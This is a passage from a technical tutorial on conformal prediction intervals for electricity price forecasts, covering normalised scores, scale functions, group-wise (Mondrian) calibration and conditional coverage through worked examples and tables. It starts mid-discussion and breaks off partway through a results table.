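Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022) note in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* that forecasting over time does not satisfy exchangeability. If the market has become more volatile since the calibration period, the new error is more likely to have rank 20 than rank 1, so P(R ≤ k) need not equal k/(n + 1). Both bounds in the proof depend on that equality, so coverage may be too low after a rise in volatility and too high after a fall.

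The relation between the rank and the threshold still holds, as does the rounding, because both apply to any list of numbers. The score function must still be fixed in advance, but when the days are not exchangeable, this does not generally make the scores exchangeable.

Ramos and colleagues analyse two ways the Beta distribution can fail. If the new errors come from a different distribution, realised coverage depends on that distribution and not on the F that produced the calibration errors. If the calibration errors depend on each other, the k-th smallest of them no longer follows the Beta distribution, even when the error distribution never changes. Dependence also undermines Vovk's correction, because the binomial count assumes independent draws, while a volatile fortnight can produce most of the year's large errors.

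However, the guarantee can hold even when the error variance changes. If the grid operator's volatile days occur at random, the errors are heteroscedastic but still exchangeable, so the theorem holds. Exchangeability fails when volatile days cluster, because the order of the days then carries information.

The theorem also requires only the scores to be exchangeable. Prices may trend upwards or follow the seasons without affecting coverage if the model captures these patterns and leaves exchangeable errors. If the errors grow and shrink over time, the absolute errors are not exchangeable, but the normalised scores can be if error size is predicted well enough that the ratio of error to predicted size keeps the same distribution.

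## Dividing errors by their predicted size

Normalised conformal prediction varies the width of the trader's intervals by adding a second model, the scale function, which predicts how large the forecast's error will be. For inputs x (the weekday, the wind forecast, yesterday's prices), write ŷ(x) for the point forecast and σ̂(x) for the predicted error size. The method has six steps:

1. Split the past observations into a part for fitting and a calibration set of n observations.
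2. Fit the point forecast on the first part.
3. Fit the scale function on the same part, so that it predicts the size of the forecast's error from the inputs.
4. Compute the score |y − ŷ(x)| / σ̂(x) for every observation in the calibration set.
5. Sort the scores and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold q.
6. For a new case, compute ŷ(x) and σ̂(x). The interval runs from ŷ(x) − q σ̂(x) to ŷ(x) + q σ̂(x).

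As in the basic method, the interval contains exactly the prices whose score is at most q. The coverage guarantee still holds because both models depend only on the fitting data, so the calibration scores remain exchangeable with the new score.

*Skew-adaptive conformal prediction* (2026) presents this score as the canonical choice for the split method. The interval is still symmetric around the forecast.

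### The 19 errors, rescaled

Suppose the trader's scale function predicts an error of 4 euros on calm days and 12 euros on volatile ones. Eleven of the 19 calibration days were calm and eight were volatile:

| Day | Predicted size | Absolute errors | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1, 1.25, 1.25, 1.5, 2 |
| Volatile | 12 | 7, 9, 10, 12, 14, 16, 20, 30 | 0.58, 0.75, 0.83, 1, 1.17, 1.33, 1.67, 2.5 |

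For a 90% interval the rank is still 18. The largest score is 2.5, from the 30-euro error, and the 18th smallest is 2.0, from the 8-euro error on a calm day. That 8-euro error scores higher than a 20-euro error on a volatile day because it is larger relative to the error the scale function predicted.

The threshold is therefore 2.0, and the intervals are ±8 euros on calm days and ±24 euros on volatile days. A forecast of 85 euros becomes an interval of 77 to 93 on a calm day and 61 to 109 on a volatile day. The average half-width over the 19 days is 14.7 euros, compared with 20 for the constant interval.

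The saving depends on the target coverage:

| Target coverage | Threshold | Calm days | Volatile days | Mean half-width | Constant half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | ±4 | ±12 | 7.4 | 6 |
| 80% | 1.5 | ±6 | ±18 | 11.1 | 14 |
| 90% | 2.0 | ±8 | ±24 | 14.7 | 20 |
| 95% | 2.5 | ±10 | ±30 | 18.4 | 30 |

At 50% coverage, normalising makes the intervals wider on average. The constant interval of ±6 contains ten of the 19 errors, all from calm days. It can meet the target without being wide enough for volatile days, whereas the normalised interval widens on those days.

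Only the ratio between the predicted sizes affects the intervals. If the scale function had predicted 8 and 24 euros, every score would be half as large, the threshold would be 1.0, and the intervals would be the same. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) gives the more general rule that any order-preserving transformation of the score leaves the intervals unchanged. So σ̂ can estimate the average error, the standard deviation or anything else proportional to them.

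The threshold corrects the overall scale of the predicted error sizes but cannot correct the ratio between them. If the trader swapped the two sizes, the threshold would be 5.0 and the intervals would be ±60 euros on calm days and ±20 euros on volatile ones. They would still have 90% marginal coverage, with an average half-width of 43 euros.

Normalising can also widen the intervals when the errors are equally large in all conditions, because any variation in the predicted sizes is then noise. Lei and colleagues expect somewhat wider intervals in this case, though the increase was small in their own simulation. The increase depends on how much the predicted sizes vary. Suppose the errors are normal with constant variance, and the scale function is 20% too high on half the days and 20% too low on the other half. The 90% intervals must then be about 6% wider on average. If the scale function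 is off by 50% in each direction, they must be 56% wider.

### A second regression on the errors

The scale function is usually a second regression model. The forecaster fits the point forecast, records its absolute errors on the fitting data and trains the second model to predict them from the inputs. This model estimates the mean absolute deviation, the average size of the error for given inputs. Lei and colleagues prefer this measure to the standard deviation because some heavy-tailed distributions have a finite mean absolute deviation but no finite standard deviation.

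In a test on 1,000 simulated points whose noise grew with the input, smoothing splines (flexible fitted curves) supplied both the forecasts and the predicted error sizes. The normalised 90% intervals were 1.105 wide on average, compared with 1.247 for constant-width intervals, and both kinds covered almost exactly 90% of new points.

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, ran a larger comparison on 11 public data sets, with 20 random splits of each. They divided each outcome by its mean absolute value, so a width of 2 means twice the typical size of the outcome. The average widths of the 90% intervals were:

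| Point forecast | Scale function | Constant width | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Average of the 11 nearest neighbours | 3.06 | 2.94 |
| Random forest | Random forest | 2.24 | 1.82 |
| Neural network | Neural network | 2.16 | 1.81 |

Coverage was within 0.2 percentage points of 90% for all six methods. Dividing errors by their predicted size narrowed the intervals by 19% for the random forest, which averages many decision trees, and by 16% for the network, but by only 4% for ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients. The gain was also small in a simulation with changing variance and outliers, where the forest's intervals narrowed from 2.91 to 2.86. Romano and colleagues were promoting a rival method that predicts the two ends of the interval directly, and its intervals averaged about 1.4 on the same 11 data sets.

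Kath and Ziel use the same algorithm, inputs and tuning parameters for the error model as for the price model. For example, they pair a support vector machine that forecasts prices with another that forecasts errors. This is convenient, but price level and price uncertainty need not depend on the same inputs in the same way. Kath and Ziel acknowledge that the method does not require the two models to match.

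### Nearest neighbours

Papadopoulos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour forecast, which predicts the average outcome of the k most similar past cases. Distant neighbours suggest that a case is hard to forecast, because there is little relevant data. Widely differing outcomes among the neighbours also suggest difficulty, even when the neighbours are close.

They measure the first sign by λ, the sum of the distances to the k neighbours divided by the median of that sum over the training cases. They measure the second by ξ, the standard deviation of the neighbours' outcomes divided by its median over the training cases. A typical case therefore has λ and ξ near 1, whatever the units of the data.

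Their six scores divide the error by different combinations of the two. Three add a constant γ (gamma), as in γ + λ, and the other three use exponentials, as in exp(γλ). With γ = 0.5, the value they use throughout, a case three times as far from its neighbours as is typical gets an interval 2.3 times as wide as the typical case under the first form and 2.7 times as wide under the second. At six times the typical distance, the factors are 4.3 and 12.2, so the exponential form widens intervals much more for unusual cases.

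With a split and the three additive scores, the median interval widths on two standard data sets were:

| Divisor | Boston house values, 90% | Boston, 99% | Abalone age, 90% | Abalone, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 38.8 | 6.7 | 16.6 |
| γ + λ (distance) | 11.6 | 30.4 | 6.2 | 14.0 |
| γ + ξ (spread of outcomes) | 11.1 | 36.7 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| γ + λ + ξ (both) | 10.7 | 28.9 | 5.9 | 14.0 |

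Dividing by the spread of outcomes works better at 90%, but distance works better at 99%. On the Boston data, this is probably because the forecast uses only four neighbours. Four house values can agree by chance, which gives a small divisor and a very large score if the forecast is wrong. The calibration set had 99 cases, so the 99% threshold was the largest score, and one such score was enough to set it.

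Papadopoulos and colleagues also argue that, with γ set to zero, ξ becomes proportional to the true standard deviation of the outcomes if the outcomes are normal, their mean and variance change smoothly with the inputs, and there are plenty of data. The intervals then approach those a forecaster who knew the true distribution would use.

### The forecaster's own spread

Some forecasting methods already produce a measure of uncertainty, so there is no need to fit a separate scale function. An ensemble, for example, averages the forecasts of several models, and the standard deviation of those forecasts can serve as σ̂. If seven models predict 80, 82, 84, 85, 86, 88 and 90 euros, the forecast is 85 euros and σ̂ is 3.2 euros.

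In *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting*, Gangwar, Bains and Brahma (2026) train an ensemble of seven gradient-boosted tree models on different random resamples of the data and vary each model's settings by up to 10%, so that their forecasts differ more where the data constrain them less. Their full method reduced the Winkler score by up to 35% compared with competing methods at four sites, but it also calibrates the two sides of the interval and different groups of hours separately, so the gain can't be attributed to the ensemble spread alone.

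Ensemble spread measures how much the models disagree, which is only one cause of forecast error. With abundant data, all seven models may forecast 85 euros for an hour when prices are routinely 30 euros away from that. Dewolf and colleagues noted in their 2021 comparison that ensemble spread often has no clear probabilistic meaning, because forecasters tend to build ensembles in an ad hoc way. Conformal calibration doesn't require the spread to have such a meaning, but it does need the spread to be larger where errors are larger.

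A mean-variance model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each case. Forecasters usually fit both by maximum likelihood under a normal distribution. The ordinary 90% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.645 predicted standard deviations. Dewolf and colleagues (2023) treat this model as the standard example of normalised conformal prediction, which replaces 1.645 with the threshold from the calibration set. If the errors are normal and the model's standard deviations are all half as large as they should be, the threshold comes out near 3.3, which gives the intervals about the right width.

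Gaussian processes also supply a variance. They treat outcomes as jointly normal, with a covariance that depends on how similar the inputs are. The variance for a new case is

Σ** − (Σ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ Σ*,

where Σ** is its variance before any data arrive, Σ the covariance matrix of the training outcomes, and Σ* the covariances between those outcomes and the new one. With a single training case and equal prior variances v, this is v(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two cases. It is 0.19v if r is 0.9, and v if the cases are unrelated.

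For a given covariance function, the variance in this formula grows with distance from the training data, much like λ. It does not grow where prices have been erratic, because the formula does not use the training outcomes. A user who expects prices to be more erratic near some inputs must build this into the covariance function.

### A scale learned for short intervals

All of these scale functions are designed to describe the errors, and short intervals are a by-product. Xie, Barber and Candès (2024), in *Boosted Conformal Prediction Intervals*, optimise the interval itself. They start with an ordinary point forecast and scale function, then adjust both by gradient boosting, which adds small decision trees one after another, each fitted to reduce a loss.

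If the goal is short intervals, the loss to minimise is their average width, 2 × (mean predicted size) × (threshold). In the trader's example it is 2 × 7.37 × 2.0 = 29.5 euros. Changing the predicted sizes can change both the mean and the threshold. If the trader lowers the size for volatile days from 12 to 10, the score of the 20-euro error rises from 1.67 to 2.0, but the 18th smallest score, which sets the threshold, is still 2.0. The interval on volatile days shrinks to ±20 euros, and the mean half-width falls from 14.7 to 13.1 euros.

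The trader must make this adjustment without the calibration set. Xie and colleagues use the fitting data, holding out each of several parts in turn to act as the calibration set, and choose the number of boosting rounds that gives the shortest intervals on average. The threshold is a ranked score and has no smooth derivative, so they replace it with a smooth approximation during boosting. They then calibrate in the normal way on data that the boosting never used, so the coverage guarantee still applies.

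On the same 11 data sets, boosting reduced the average width by 21%, from 1.677 to 1.317, starting from random forests for both the forecast and the scale. Intervals for the number of comments on blog posts shrank from 2.056 to 0.972, while those for school test scores stayed at 0.179. For each data set, the paper lists results at the best of several ratios between fitting and calibration data, which makes the intervals look narrower both before and after boosting. Each run took between ten minutes and five hours.

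Xie and colleagues warn against optimising width alone, because the shortest intervals tend to cover too often where outcomes vary little and too rarely where they vary a lot. The trader's 50% intervals are an extreme case. The intervals that contain ten of the 19 errors and are narrowest on average are ±6 euros on calm days and zero width on volatile days, for a mean half-width of 3.5 euros. The same boosting procedure can optimise for even coverage instead.

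### Scale functions trained on in-sample errors

The easiest training errors to obtain are the point forecast's in-sample errors, which Kath and Ziel use for their error model. These errors are too small, but the threshold corrects for that if they are all too small by the same factor. If the trader's scale function predicted 2 and 6 euros instead of 4 and 12, the threshold would double to 4.0 and the intervals would be the same.

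Overfitting does harm when it shrinks some errors more than others. Suppose a flexible model follows the noise of volatile days so closely that the in-sample errors average 1 euro on calm days and 1.5 on volatile ones. The threshold is then 13.3, and the intervals are ±13.3 and ±20, much closer to a constant width. The mean half-width rises from 14.7 to 16.1.

Romano and colleagues regard this as the method's more fundamental weakness. A large neural network often predicts best when it fits its training data almost perfectly, but its in-sample errors then carry little information about where new errors will be large. A forecast that copies the most similar past day is the extreme case, because all its in-sample errors are zero. A scale function trained on these errors predicts zero everywhere. If the forecaster adds a constant to avoid dividing by zero, the method becomes plain split conformal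 prediction.

Random forests with fully grown trees are less affected than their close fit suggests. Each tree trains on a random resample of the data, and each observation is missing from about 37% of these resamples. The other trees reproduce its outcome almost exactly, so its in-sample error is roughly 37% of its held-out error. This factor is about the same on calm and volatile days, so it largely cancels.

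One remedy is to give the scale function out-of-fold errors:

1. Divide the fitting data into five parts.
2. Fit the forecast on four parts and record its errors on the fifth.
3. Repeat this for each part, so that every fitting observation has one held-out error.
4. Train the scale function on these errors.
5. Fit the final forecast on all the fitting data.

*Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) uses this procedure with a gradient-boosting forecast and warns that, without it, the intervals become closer to constant width. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) also uses five folds, to estimate the mean absolute error with spline curves. The temporary models are trained on only 80% of the fitting data, so their errors are probably a little larger than those of the final forecast, but the threshold corrects for this if the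 excess is similar across conditions.

The other remedy is a third split. In some of its simulations, *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) fits a linear forecast on half of the fitting data, and a random forest learns the scale from the forecast's errors on the other half. This is simpler but leaves each model less data. In Kath and Ziel's window of 330 days, 75% for fitting is about 247 days, so a third split would leave each model about 124. With out-of-fold errors, both models can use all 247 days, but this takes five extra fits.

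The scale function must not use the calibration data, but the forecaster can still obtain held-out errors within the fitting data. Romano and colleagues are therefore too strict when they write that the method must use the training errors for its coverage to be valid.

Neighbour distance avoids the problem because it doesn't use errors. The spread of neighbours' outcomes also avoids it, because a calibration case is never among its own neighbours. A mean-variance model still has the problem, because maximum likelihood training pushes its predicted standard deviation down wherever it has fitted the training outcomes closely.

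### Predicted sizes near zero

A small divisor turns an ordinary error into a huge score. Suppose the scale function had predicted 0.1 euros instead of 4 on two of the trader's calm days, when the errors were 3 and 5. Their scores would be 30 and 50, taking ranks 18 and 19. The threshold would then be 30, and the intervals would be ±120 on ordinary calm days, ±360 on volatile days and only ±3 on days with a predicted size of 0.1. Average coverage would still hold, but the intervals would be useless.

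A linear regression can predict a negative error size because its output has no lower limit. A negative prediction makes the score negative and puts the lower end of the interval above the upper end.

Gangwar and colleagues ran into the first problem in solar forecasts for the early morning and late evening, when all seven models nearly agree. They set a floor at the 5th to 7th percentile of the ensemble spread, depending on how far ahead the forecast looks. *Steel Fatigue Strength* uses a floor of one tenth of the mean training error, which affects only the cases that fall below it.

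Kath and Ziel take the absolute value of the predicted error. This removes negative divisors but not tiny ones, and it reverses the order of the negative predictions. A regression output of −5 presumably indicates a calmer hour than an output of −1, yet it gives an interval five times as wide. Setting negative predictions to zero, as *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction* does, keeps the order, but the scale still needs a positive minimum if it is used as a divisor. Modelling the logarithm of the error and exponentiating the prediction also keeps the scale positive.

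The most common safeguard is to add a constant γ to every predicted size, so that the score is |y − ŷ(x)| / (σ̂(x) + γ). Unlike a floor, it affects every case. With the trader's 19 errors, the results are:

| γ (euros) | Divisors | Threshold | Calm days | Volatile days | Mean half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 12 | 2.0 | ±8 | ±24 | 14.7 |
| 1 | 5 and 13 | 1.6 | ±8 | ±20.8 | 13.4 |
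| 4 | 8 and 16 | 1.25 | ±10 | ±20 | 14.2 |
| 20 | 24 and 32 | 0.625 | ±15 | ±20 | 17.1 |

In this example, a small constant shortens the intervals. As the constant grows, the two widths converge until the method again gives ±20 every day. The distortion is greatest where the predicted size is small, and on the trader's calm days γ = 20 nearly doubles the width. Dewolf and colleagues (2023) warn that a poorly tuned constant causes a strong bias when the variance is small relative to the constant.

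The right constant depends on the units. An offset of 4 is moderate for the trader, whose prices are in euros, but it would do almost nothing if the prices were in cents. Papadopoulos and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the median first.

Romano and colleagues set γ to 1 after dividing the outcomes by their mean absolute value, and they report that this did considerably better than no constant. Their constant-width random forest intervals had an average half-width of 1.12, so the typical error was probably well below 1. If so, the constant must have made up most of the divisor in many cases, especially since the predicted sizes came from shrunken in-sample errors. Adding a constant to the predicted size also stops the 37% factor for random forests from cancelling. Their comparison may therefore understate how well the normalised method can do with out-of-fold errors and a smaller constant.

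### Fitting the scale on the calibration errors

Training the scale function on the calibration errors breaks the rule that the score must be fixed before calibration, even though those errors are held out and using them would avoid the extra folds. The scale function adapts to the calibration errors but not to the new one, so the calibration scores are too small.

In the worst case, the scale function assigns each day the absolute error of the most similar calibration day. Every calibration day is most similar to itself, so every calibration score is 1, and so is the threshold. The interval for a new day then extends on either side of the forecast by the absolute error on the most similar calibration day. If errors on similar days follow the same distribution, the new day's absolute error is the smaller of the two only half the time, so a nominal 90% interval covers about 50% of outcomes,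 even with more calibration data.

Simpler scale functions do less damage. A single constant does no damage because it cancels, and two values estimated from several hundred errors would adapt to those errors only slightly. Choosing γ can cause the same problem. If the trader picked γ = 1 because it gave the shortest intervals in the table above, the calibration errors would have influenced the score. Tuning γ on the out-of-fold errors from the fitting data avoids this.

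Gangwar and colleagues set the floor at a percentile of the ensemble spreads on the calibration days. This uses the inputs but not the errors, and should matter little when the calibration set is large. Including the new case's spread when computing the percentile would treat that case the same way as the calibration cases. They also multiply all their thresholds by a common factor, chosen so that coverage on the calibration data is one percentage point above the target. The standard proof does not cover this step, and the extra point is a practical safety margin. They introduced the factor partly because neighbouring stretches of weather data are not strictly exchangeable.

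## Coverage on calm and volatile days

The grid operator's constant-width intervals reached 90% coverage overall but missed the peak on nearly half of the volatile days. Suppose instead that half of all days are calm, with normal forecast errors of standard deviation 1, and the other half are volatile, with standard deviation 3. A constant-width interval needs a half-width of about 3.85 to contain 90% of outcomes overall. This interval contains 99.99% of outcomes on calm days and 80% on volatile days. In a year with 180 days of each kind, about 36 outcomes fall outside the interval, almost all on volatile days.

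If the forecaster knows both standard deviations and divides each error by the one for that type of day, the threshold is 1.645. The half-width is then 1.645 on calm days and 4.93 on volatile days, and coverage is 90% on both. The average half-width falls to 3.29, and the average Winkler score falls from 10.5 to 8.3.

With constant width, coverage on volatile days gets worse as such days become rarer, because they have less influence on the threshold:

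| Share of volatile days | Half-width for 90% overall | Coverage on calm days | Coverage on volatile days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.85 | 99.99% | 80% |
| 20% (the grid operator) | 2.4 | 98% | 57% |
| 5% | 1.8 | 92% | 45% |

Conditional coverage rules this out. In its strictest form it requires, for almost every input x,

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug should lower their blood pressure. If 5% of patients are under 25, a 95% marginal guarantee allows the range to be wrong for all of them, as long as it is right for everyone else.

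### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved that a method cannot guarantee conditional coverage for every possible distribution unless its intervals are uselessly wide. This is because a finite data set contains no information about most individual input values. For example, if the trader's inputs include a temperature forecast, which can take any value in a continuous range, a data set of 999 past days leaves out most of the possible values.

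1. Choose a temperature band so narrow that only one day in a million falls inside it. With probability 99.9%, none of the 999 days does.
2. Imagine an altered market that is identical except inside this band, where the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 million euros.
3. The data from the two markets look the same with probability 99.9%, so the method produces the same intervals for both.
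4. In the altered market, intervals inside the band must contain 90% of the million-euro span on average. In the real market they must therefore average at least 899,000 euros in length, although nothing unusual happens there.

The argument works for any band and any span, so the average length is infinite at almost every temperature. A trivial method meets the requirement by returning every possible price with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise.

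The result does not apply to input values that have positive probability. For example, 999 days of data include about 143 Mondays, so it is reasonable to ask for coverage on Mondays. Assumptions about the distribution also help. If the distribution of prices changes smoothly with temperature, days with similar temperatures are informative, and some methods approach conditional coverage as the data grow. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites another example, a method by Zhang and Candès with an approximate guarantee for scores that follow a mixture distribution.

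One compromise is to require 90% coverage in every subgroup that contains at least a share δ of all days. Split conformal prediction can achieve this if the trader lowers the target miss rate from α to αδ. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the trader would use 99% intervals. Only 1% of days are then misses, so even if they all fall in a subgroup containing a tenth of the days, that subgroup's miss rate is 10%.

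This is a crude solution, but Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better when the inputs are continuous. For normal errors with constant variance, their lower bound is the width of the 99% interval, which is 57% wider than the 90% interval. The difficulty comes from requiring coverage in every subgroup, including arbitrary collections of days. Coverage is feasible for a short list of groups fixed in advance.

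### When normalised scores cover every group equally

Normalised conformal prediction uses one threshold for all days, so coverage is equal across groups only if the scores have the same distribution in each. In their 2023 paper, Dewolf and colleagues prove that this holds when outcomes have the form

y = μ(x) + σ(x) ε,

where μ is the centre, σ the scale and ε is noise whose distribution does not depend on the inputs. If the forecast is μ and the scale function is σ, the score is |y − μ(x)| / σ(x) = |ε|. It has the same distribution on calm and volatile days, so with independent data one threshold gives the same coverage in every group that the inputs define, at every target level. The noise can have any shape, including a skewed one.

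However, the noise distribution must have the same shape on calm and volatile days. Suppose the trader knows both standard deviations exactly, but the noise is normal on calm days and follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, on volatile days. If there are equal numbers of each, the coverage of 90% intervals happens to be within 0.2 percentage points of 90% on both. But 99% intervals cover 99.6% of outcomes on calm days and 98.4% on volatile ones, so they miss more than four times as often on volatile days.

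As in the trader's example, a scale function that is wrong by a constant factor does not change the intervals, because the threshold adjusts to cancel the factor. When Dewolf and colleagues multiplied the standard deviation by five in their simulations, the coverage of the normalised method stayed the same in every variance group.

The same mistake does matter for conformalised quantile regression, Romano and colleagues' rival method. It widens or narrows every predicted interval by the same amount at each end, which cannot correct a proportional error. If the predicted half-widths are 0.82 on calm days and 2.47 on volatile ones, half of what they should be, the method adds about 1.54 to both, and coverage is 98% on calm days and 82% on volatile ones.

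Similarly, bias in the point forecast leaves coverage equal if it is proportional to the scale, because it then shifts ε by the same amount everywhere. A constant bias makes coverage unequal: if every forecast is 1 unit too low in the two-state example, normalised 90% intervals cover 85% of outcomes on calm days and 95% on volatile ones. Coverage falls short on calm days because a bias of 1 is large relative to their usual errors.

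### A scale function with the wrong pattern

In practice, a scale function's errors vary from day to day. Dewolf and colleagues tested this with simulated normal outcomes whose standard deviation was a tenth of their mean. They sorted cases into three equal groups by variance and measured the coverage of 90% intervals on 20 test sets of 1,000 cases each.

They then replaced the true variance σ² with 5(σ² − 0.5)² + 0.5, which turns true variances of 0.3 and 0.7 both into 0.7 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. They chose this formula because most models in their experiments estimated the variance about right where noise was high and far too high where noise was low. They also formed the three groups from these wrong variances, as a user who does not know the true ones would have to do.

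| Score | Variance used for grouping | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | True | 95.1% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Normalised | True | 90.5% | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| Plain | Misspecified | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Normalised | Misspecified | 88.6% | 89.7% | 93.1% |

Normalising with the true variance removes almost all of the difference in coverage between groups. With the wrong variance, coverage ranges from 88.6% to 93.1% across groups, although it is still 90.5% overall.

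The plain scores look perfect in the third row only because of how the cases are grouped. The group with low estimated variance consists of cases whose true variance is medium, and the other two groups are even mixtures of truly calm and truly volatile cases. The plain intervals have not changed, so they still cover about 95% of the truly calm cases and 86% of the truly volatile ones, but these rates average out in the mixed groups. A forecaster who checks coverage only in groups formed from the scale function's predictions can therefore miss a serious problem.

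### Separate calibration for each group

A forecaster who does not trust the scale function can calibrate each group separately. This is Mondrian conformal prediction, named after the painter Piet Mondrian, whose canvases consist of rectangular blocks. The forecaster fixes the groups in advance, sorts the calibration cases into them and applies the rank rule within each. A new case gets the threshold of its own group. The guarantee is

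P(Y ∈ C(X) | group k) ≥ 1 − α for every group k,

and it needs only exchangeability within each group. Unlike the result for normalised scores, it needs neither a correct scale function nor noise of one fixed shape.

The drawback is that each group needs enough calibration cases of its own, which *pintervals* (2026), a paper on an R package for prediction intervals, describes as the limiting factor for narrow intervals. Of the trader's 19 errors, 11 are from calm days and eight from volatile ones. For a 90% interval, the rank for calm days is ⌈12 × 0.9⌉ = 11, so the threshold is the largest calm error, 8 euros. Eight volatile errors are one too few for a 90% threshold, so the interval for volatile days is infinite. At 80%, the intervals are ±6 euros on calm days and ±30 on volatile ones, compared with ±6 and ±18 for the normalised method. The volatile interval is so wide because a single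 error of 30 euros determines its width.

Small groups also make realised coverage less predictable. Splitting 364 calibration errors into three groups of about 121 raises the standard deviation of coverage from 1.6 percentage points to 2.7 in each group. Volatile days are usually the rarest, so the group that most needs its own threshold tends to have the least data.

Dividing errors by their predicted size and then calibrating each group separately combines the two approaches. The interval width can then vary within a group, and the separate thresholds correct the scale function where it is too high or too low for a whole group.

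The groups can even depend on the outcome, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain. The trader could ask for 90% coverage on days when the price turns out to exceed 200 euros. The method then compares each candidate price only with the scores in its own group, so it checks 210 euros against past days above 200 euros. The resulting set of prices may have gaps.

Groups in Mondrian conformal prediction cannot overlap. If the trader wants 90% coverage on windy days and also on weekends, a windy Sunday belongs to both groups. One solution is to calibrate all four combinations separately, which leaves less data for each. Barber and colleagues instead use the largest threshold of any group that contains the new case, but according to *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), this can be infeasible to compute and can produce intervals far wider than necessary. That paper presents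 a less conservative method for overlapping groups, based on quantile regression. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) also handles overlapping groups, and allows fractional membership when the forecaster cannot directly observe which group a case belongs to.

Mondrian calibration guarantees coverage only on average within each group. If a group mixes calm and volatile days, it may have 90% coverage overall but less on its volatile days. In the simulation with the wrong variance formula, Mondrian calibration of the plain scores would have changed almost nothing, because all three groups already had 90.5% coverage.

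### Results on six real data sets

Dewolf and colleagues also compared the methods on six public data sets, which ranged from 372 construction projects to 9,568 power-plant measurements. They used four types of model that estimate their own uncertainty: neural networks and random forests that predict quantiles, a mean-variance network, and an ensemble of mean-variance networks. They tested each data set on ten random splits, using 90% intervals and dividing the data into three equal groups by estimated variance.

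Separate calibration kept coverage centred on 90% in all three groups. With a single threshold, coverage in individual groups was often far above or far below 90%, even with normalised scores. A model that covered too little on one data set could cover too much on another. The real models evidently did not meet the conditions of the theorem closely enough for normalising alone to equalise coverage.

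The comparison favours separate calibration because the test measures coverage in the same groups that the method calibrates. The true variance is unknown on real data, so the researchers could not determine whether the single-threshold methods failed because their intervals were poor or because the groups were wrong. Some of the variation is also due to chance. The smallest data set leaves about 25 test cases per group in each split, so measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points even if the true coverage is exactly 90%.

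### Comparing the scores across groups

Equal coverage depends on the scores having the same distribution in every group, which a forecaster can check without a separate test set. Dewolf and colleagues recommend plotting the cumulative distribution of the calibration scores (the share of scores below each value) for all cases together and for each group. If the curves coincide, one threshold is enough. If they differ, the height of a group's curve at the common threshold is approximately that group's coverage.

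The trader can compare coverage on calm and volatile days by counting. For 80% target coverage, the plain threshold is 14 euros, and all 11 calm errors (100%) but only five of the eight volatile ones (63%) fall within it. The normalised threshold is 1.5, and ten of the 11 calm scores (91%) and six of the eight volatile ones (75%) fall within it. Coverage is more even with normalised scores, though eight volatile days are far too few for a firm conclusion.

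Curves can also cross at the threshold by accident. In the simulation with the true variance, the plain scores of the medium group had about the right coverage at 90%, even though their distribution differed from the overall one. A forecaster who needs intervals at several levels should therefore compare the whole curves. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this formally by measuring the largest vertical gap between two curves.

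Dewolf and colleagues suggest a bootstrap test for a single target level. The forecaster repeatedly resamples the scores of two groups with replacement, estimates the relevant quantile for each group, and records the difference between the two. If the middle 97.5% of these differences excludes zero, that is evidence against using one threshold for both groups.

These checks can miss the same problem as the coverage table. With the wrong variance formula, the plain scores had matching curves because each group mixed days with different error variances. It is safer to also group days by something that does not come from the scale function, such as the hour, the season or the wind forecast. A forecaster who intends to change the score after seeing the plots should make them from out-of-fold errors in the fitting data, since the score must be fixed before calibration.

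Xie and colleagues search for problem groups automatically with a contrast tree, which repeatedly splits the input space to find the regions where coverage deviates most from the target. Their boosting procedure can then reduce the largest deviation, but it does not guarantee better conditional coverage. A search over many regions will find some apparent deviations by chance, especially in small data sets.

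### Width-adaptive conformal inference

The methods so far assume exchangeable data, at least within groups. Adaptive conformal inference drops this assumption and adjusts the miss rate that it uses to pick the threshold after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers the working rate αₜ, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it slightly. This controls the long-run miss rate, but it uses a single working rate for calm and volatile days.

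*Enhancing reliability in prediction intervals using point forecasters* (Sebastián, González-Guillén and Juan, 2024) describes width-adaptive conformal inference, which keeps a separate working rate for each interval width. The method starts from an interval whose width already varies with the expected difficulty of the forecast, and uses the working rate for that width to pick the correction. After the outcome, it updates the rate for that width in full and the rates for similar widths partially. An observation at width L changes the rate at width L′ by a fraction exp(−(L − L′)²/(2s²)) of the full update, where s sets how far the influence spreads.

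Suppose the target coverage is 80%, γ is 0.02 and s is 3 euros. A miss on a day with an initial width of 30 euros lowers the working rate for that width from 20% to 18.4%. The rate for a width of 36 euros falls only to 19.8%, and the rate for 60 euros does not change. Repeated misses on volatile days therefore widen the intervals for those days and leave the intervals for calm days unchanged.

They compared the two methods on a simulated series that alternated between standard deviations of 7 and 2, with an 80% target and 100 runs of 10,000 steps:

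| Method | Coverage, volatile state | Coverage, calm state | Coverage overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial intervals | 85.1% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
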